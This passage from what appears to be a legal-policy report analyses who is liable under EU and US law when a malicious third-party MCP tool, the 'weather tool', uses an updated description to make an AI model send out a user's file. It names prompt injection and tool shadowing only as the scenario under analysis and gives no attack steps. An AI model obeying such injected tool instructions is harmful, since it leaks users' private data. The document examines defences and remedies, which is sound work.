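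A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements and the foreseeable effect of other products used with the product, and the second factor matters for tool shadowing. Under the European Union's recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes users make when they aren't concentrating. A host maker would therefore struggle to defend a poor design by pointing to its permission prompts. A court can still reduce compensation if the victim was at fault, so a user who knowingly switched off every protection has a weaker claim than one who misread a prompt after seeing dozens that day.

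Host makers are also liable for third-party components under their control. A component is under the maker's control if the maker supplies it, consents to its integration or presents it as part of the product. Making a connection possible or recommending a brand isn't enough. A weather tool that the user adds by typing in its address is therefore probably outside the host maker's control. A tool in the host maker's directory is harder to classify, because listing it could count as recommending it or as presenting it as part of the product. Either way, the host maker remains liable for defects in the host itself, even when a criminal exploits them.

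The tool's developer can't escape liability for a harmful update by showing that the first version was safe, because the developer still controlled the software. The developer has a better defence if an intruder took over their account and released the update. The victim could still argue that the original tool was defective because its update system was insecure.

An online shop or platform that merely connects buyers with sellers is liable only if it led an average consumer to believe that it, or a trader under its control, supplied the product, and if it failed to name either a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier within a month of the victim's request. The rule covers platforms through which consumers make contracts with traders, so it may not cover a registry that only links to free tools.

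The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has made a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give the inner workings of AI systems as an example of such complexity. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

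A manufacturer can avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, although Finland's bill omits this defence. The defence is unlikely to help with prompt injection, because researchers have described the problem publicly for years, and a known defect does not qualify just because it is difficult to fix.

### Reporting and component checks

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security duties for products that contain software and are sold or supplied commercially. It doesn't compensate victims, but a breach of its mandatory safety rules can lead a court to presume a defect under the Product Liability Directive. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Its reporting duties, which also cover products already on the market, took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital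 products* (2026) confirms.

The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) summarises the deadlines:

| Report | Flaw that attackers are exploiting | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

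Manufacturers must also inform the affected users, but the Act sets no fixed number of hours for this. The host maker in the weather example could argue that it had no flaw to report, because the host passed on the new description as designed. But severe incidents include those that harm a product's ability to protect sensitive data, and the theft seems to qualify. Reporting does not in itself increase the company's liability. This partly answers the worry that companies will avoid looking for problems, although a victim can still sue over the problem itself.

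From December 2027, manufacturers must also check third-party components they build into their products. They might review a component's update history, look for known flaws or run security tests. If they find a flaw, they must report it to the component's maintainer, fix it in their own product and share any fix they wrote. These duties would cover an MCP software kit inside a host application, but probably not a weather tool that the user adds later.

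Manufacturers will also have to ship products with secure default settings and publicly disclose the flaws they fix. Fixing a flaw without disclosing it, as happened with OpenCode, would break the rules if the Act covered the product by then.

The Act does not cover volunteers who publish free, open-source tools without trying to make money from them, even if they accept donations, as long as they do not intend to make a profit. It does cover companies that give away software to earn money from another service, so AWS's free tool server for its paid cloud probably counts as commercial. The Product Liability Directive also excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

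The Act has a separate category for open-source software stewards, organisations that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use. The foundation that holds MCP may qualify. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some flaws and incidents, but they cannot be fined under the Act. Manufacturers can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

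The Act has a gap for remote tools. It covers an online service only if a product needs it and the product's manufacturer developed it or was responsible for its development. A stand-alone weather server running on its developer's computer is therefore probably not covered, although the same code could be if it were installed on a user's machine. The Product Liability Directive applies to software in either place.

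The following table applies both laws to the parties in a tool ecosystem. Neither law mentions MCP, so the entries are interpretations.

| Party | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Private user | Can claim; fault may reduce the award | No duties |
| Deployer | Liable as a manufacturer if it builds its own assistant | Mostly outside unless it supplies a product |
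| Host maker | Liable for the host and components under its control | Full duties |
| Model platform | Liable for software it supplies | Covered when the model service is part of its own product |
| Commercial tool developer | Liable for local and remote software | Covered for installed software; a separate remote service is probably outside |
| Volunteer developer | Outside | Outside |
| Registry | Liable in narrow cases | Not a distributor merely because it hosts open-source software |
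| Protocol designers | A written specification is information, not a product | Light duties for a foundation that supports the software kits |

### Suppliers of tools to high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act regulates what it calls high-risk AI systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and education. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system or markets it under their own name. Suppose a recruitment assistant uses an outside company's tool to check applicants' qualifications. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the assistant's provider and the tool's supplier to have a written agreement covering the necessary information, capabilities and technical access.

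CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the written agreement between a provider and its suppliers under Article 25 of the EU AI Act should enable the provider to meet its own obligations. It adds that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act. As originally adopted, Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from the agreement. The article also doesn't specify who must compensate an applicant whom an AI assistant rejects because of a faulty tool.

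The high-risk rules are not yet in force. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. An ordinary assistant that looks up the weather will not be high-risk even after those dates.

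*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes dividing duties along this chain by principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. These principles resemble the tests for dividing responsibility described earlier, but the Act's duties do not depend on them directly.

### The position in the United States

American victims mostly rely on contract, negligence and consumer protection law, which vary by state. A contract helps only those who signed it, and its terms usually limit what they can recover. If a company's assistant leaks customers' records, those customers typically have no contract with the tool's developer or the model platform.

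A victim can sue for negligence without a contract, but must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused a loss. Many states restrict claims for purely financial losses, which are the usual result of a data theft. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), however, Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer had a duty to take reasonable care of staff data on its internet-connected computers, and that the involvement of criminals did not remove that duty. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm is not enough by itself to sue for damages in federal court, so someone whose stolen data nobody has used may be unable to sue there.

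Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A host maker sued there over the weather tool couldn't defend itself by saying that the model sent the file on its own. It could still dispute causation or blame the developer, so the law doesn't decide who pays.

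The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices. It must show that a practice causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh the harm. The research on user vigilance is relevant because people can't reasonably avoid harm from an instruction that the host never shows them. Individuals can't sue under this federal law, but many states have consumer laws that let them sue.

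Strict product liability is less certain to cover software in the United States than under the EU directive, because American courts disagree about when software is a product. The American rules also mainly cover injury and property damage, so they would be of little use to the weather tool's victims.

### Guidance without legal force

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework is voluntary and doesn't create a right to compensation. It recommends that organisations limit what their agents can do, keep people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly.

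On 30 April, the NSA (2026), Australia's cyber security agency and others released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which is also non-binding. Agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote it. According to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, the document covers risks from components and integrations, which would include third-party tools. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) says it is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. The law firm also says that the document lists reduced accountability as a risk and recommends starting with lower-risk tasks.

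Such guidance can still matter in a negligence case, because a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful organisation would do. A company that gave a new agent access to all its customer records on the first day would have to explain why it ignored the advice to start small. Following the advice would help a company's defence but wouldn't guarantee success.

### What the terms of service exclude

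Model platforms try to leave the risk of third-party tools with customers. Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individuals outside Europe, the company isn't responsible for third-party services, and its total liability is limited to $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Under Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms, the company isn't responsible for losses from third-party integrations, and the limit is the greater of $100 or six months' payments. For someone on a $20 monthly plan, the limits would be $240 and $120.

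Business terms offer somewhat more protection. Anthropic promises in its commercial terms to defend paying customers against claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property, but not against claims that arise from combining the service with other companies' technology. The promise also doesn't help a customer whose tool leaked a file. GitHub, which runs one of the tool registries, provides its service "as is" and excludes liability for lost data.

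Courts don't always enforce these terms. The Product Liability Directive forbids companies from limiting their liability to victims by contract, so neither a $100 cap nor an "as is" clause would block a claim for deleted private photos. EU consumer law can also invalidate unfair terms. The caps still matter for losses the directive doesn't cover, such as stolen money, and for contracts between businesses, where courts are more willing to enforce them.

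Banks can shift the risk in a similar way, as JPMorgan's warning shows. US rules protect consumers against unauthorised transfers, but generally not against transfers by someone the customer has given the means of access, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as such a person, and a poisoned tool makes the question harder because the customer authorised the agent but not the theft.

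### The weather tool under EU and US law

Suppose the victim is a private user in Croatia who installs the tool from an independent registry in 2027. The new product liability law is in force there, but it doesn't cover the theft of a file. The user's best claim is probably under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which allows compensation for financial and emotional harm from a breach of its rules.

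The GDPR places most responsibility on controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. The dishonest developer is a controller, but may be impossible to find. The host maker may also be a controller if it decided how the assistant handles the file, though it could argue that the user made that decision by running the program at home. A controller that broke the rules avoids paying only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the harm. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a hacker's involvement doesn't automatically excuse a controller, and that a person's fear that their data will be misused can count as harm.

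A controller must normally notify the authorities of a data breach within 72 hours and tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. If the thief used a stolen password to make a bank transfer, EU payment rules would usually require the bank to refund it, unless the customer had been grossly negligent. The registry would probably owe nothing.

Now suppose the victim is a company in Pennsylvania and the file contained records of 5,000 customers. The company must notify them if the records include the kinds of data listed in the state's breach notification law, and every US state has one. The customers would probably sue the company first, because they know who it is. They could argue that *Dittman* should cover customers as well as employees, and that a careful company would not have let a session with a new weather tool access the file.

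The company could point to an approved tool list, restricted file access and its logs as evidence of reasonable care. If it had to pay, it would want to recover the money, but the developer is anonymous and the host maker's contract probably caps its liability. If the cap were one year's fees, and the company had paid $60,000 in the past year and lost $500,000, it would still bear at least $440,000. Some states don't enforce caps in cases of gross negligence, so the company could argue that the host maker was grossly negligent, but that is difficult to prove.

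### Proposals to close the gaps

One proposal would make several parties jointly liable, so that the victim could collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose a court assigns 60% of a €10,000 loss to the developer, 30% to the host maker and 10% to the registry, but the developer has disappeared. If each party pays only its own share, the victim receives €4,000. Under joint liability, the victim can collect all €10,000 from the host maker. The host maker can then recover €1,000 from the registry and must bear the other €9,000 itself.

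The Product Liability Directive already does this for parties that are liable for the same damage, but not for data theft. The main objection is that a solvent company would have to pay for harm caused by a thief. Host makers might respond by accepting tools only from large suppliers that could repay them. The directive protects small software companies by recognising contracts in which a manufacturer promises not to recover its costs from them. Covington reports that the German and Slovak bills leave out this rule, which Germany considers unnecessary under its existing contract law.

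Lawmakers could instead extend strict liability to data leaks. This would close the largest gap in the weather example and give host makers a reason to compare descriptions. But one malicious tool can cause thousands of people small losses that are hard to value, and courts could face an enormous number of claims. A fixed payment for each victim would make those claims cheaper to decide, but would overpay some people and underpay others.

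Victims would benefit if it were easier to prove that a missing safeguard caused their loss. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output in some cases. It announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Under such a presumption, a host maker might have to pay for a theft that the check it left out would not have stopped. Courts could reduce this problem by awarding a share of the loss, such as 40% if the check would have stopped 40% of similar attacks.

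Safe harbours limit liability for companies that follow recognised standards. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies with a qualifying security programme a defence to certain claims over data breaches. For AI tools, a safe harbour could require fixed versions, description checks and prompt warnings to victims. The main objection is that companies would do only what the standards require, while attackers adapt. Victims would also bear the uncompensated loss. A weaker version would treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which the victim could rebut.

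Insurance can pay victims even when the thief cannot be found, and insurers can charge less for safer products. But they need data on losses to set fair prices, and little exists for AI tools. One popular tool can also cause losses for many customers at once. Suppose 100,000 users each buy cover, and each year there is a 1% chance of an attack that costs 10,000 of them €5,000 each. The expected annual loss is €5 per user, or €500,000 in total. A year with an attack would cost €50 million, which is 100 times what an insurer would collect if it charged only the expected loss.

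The Product Liability Directive permits member states to set up compensation schemes for cases where nobody can pay, preferably funded without public money. A levy on host makers and model platforms could fund one for AI tools. Careful companies would subsidize careless ones unless companies with worse incident records paid a higher levy, which would require reliable incident reports.
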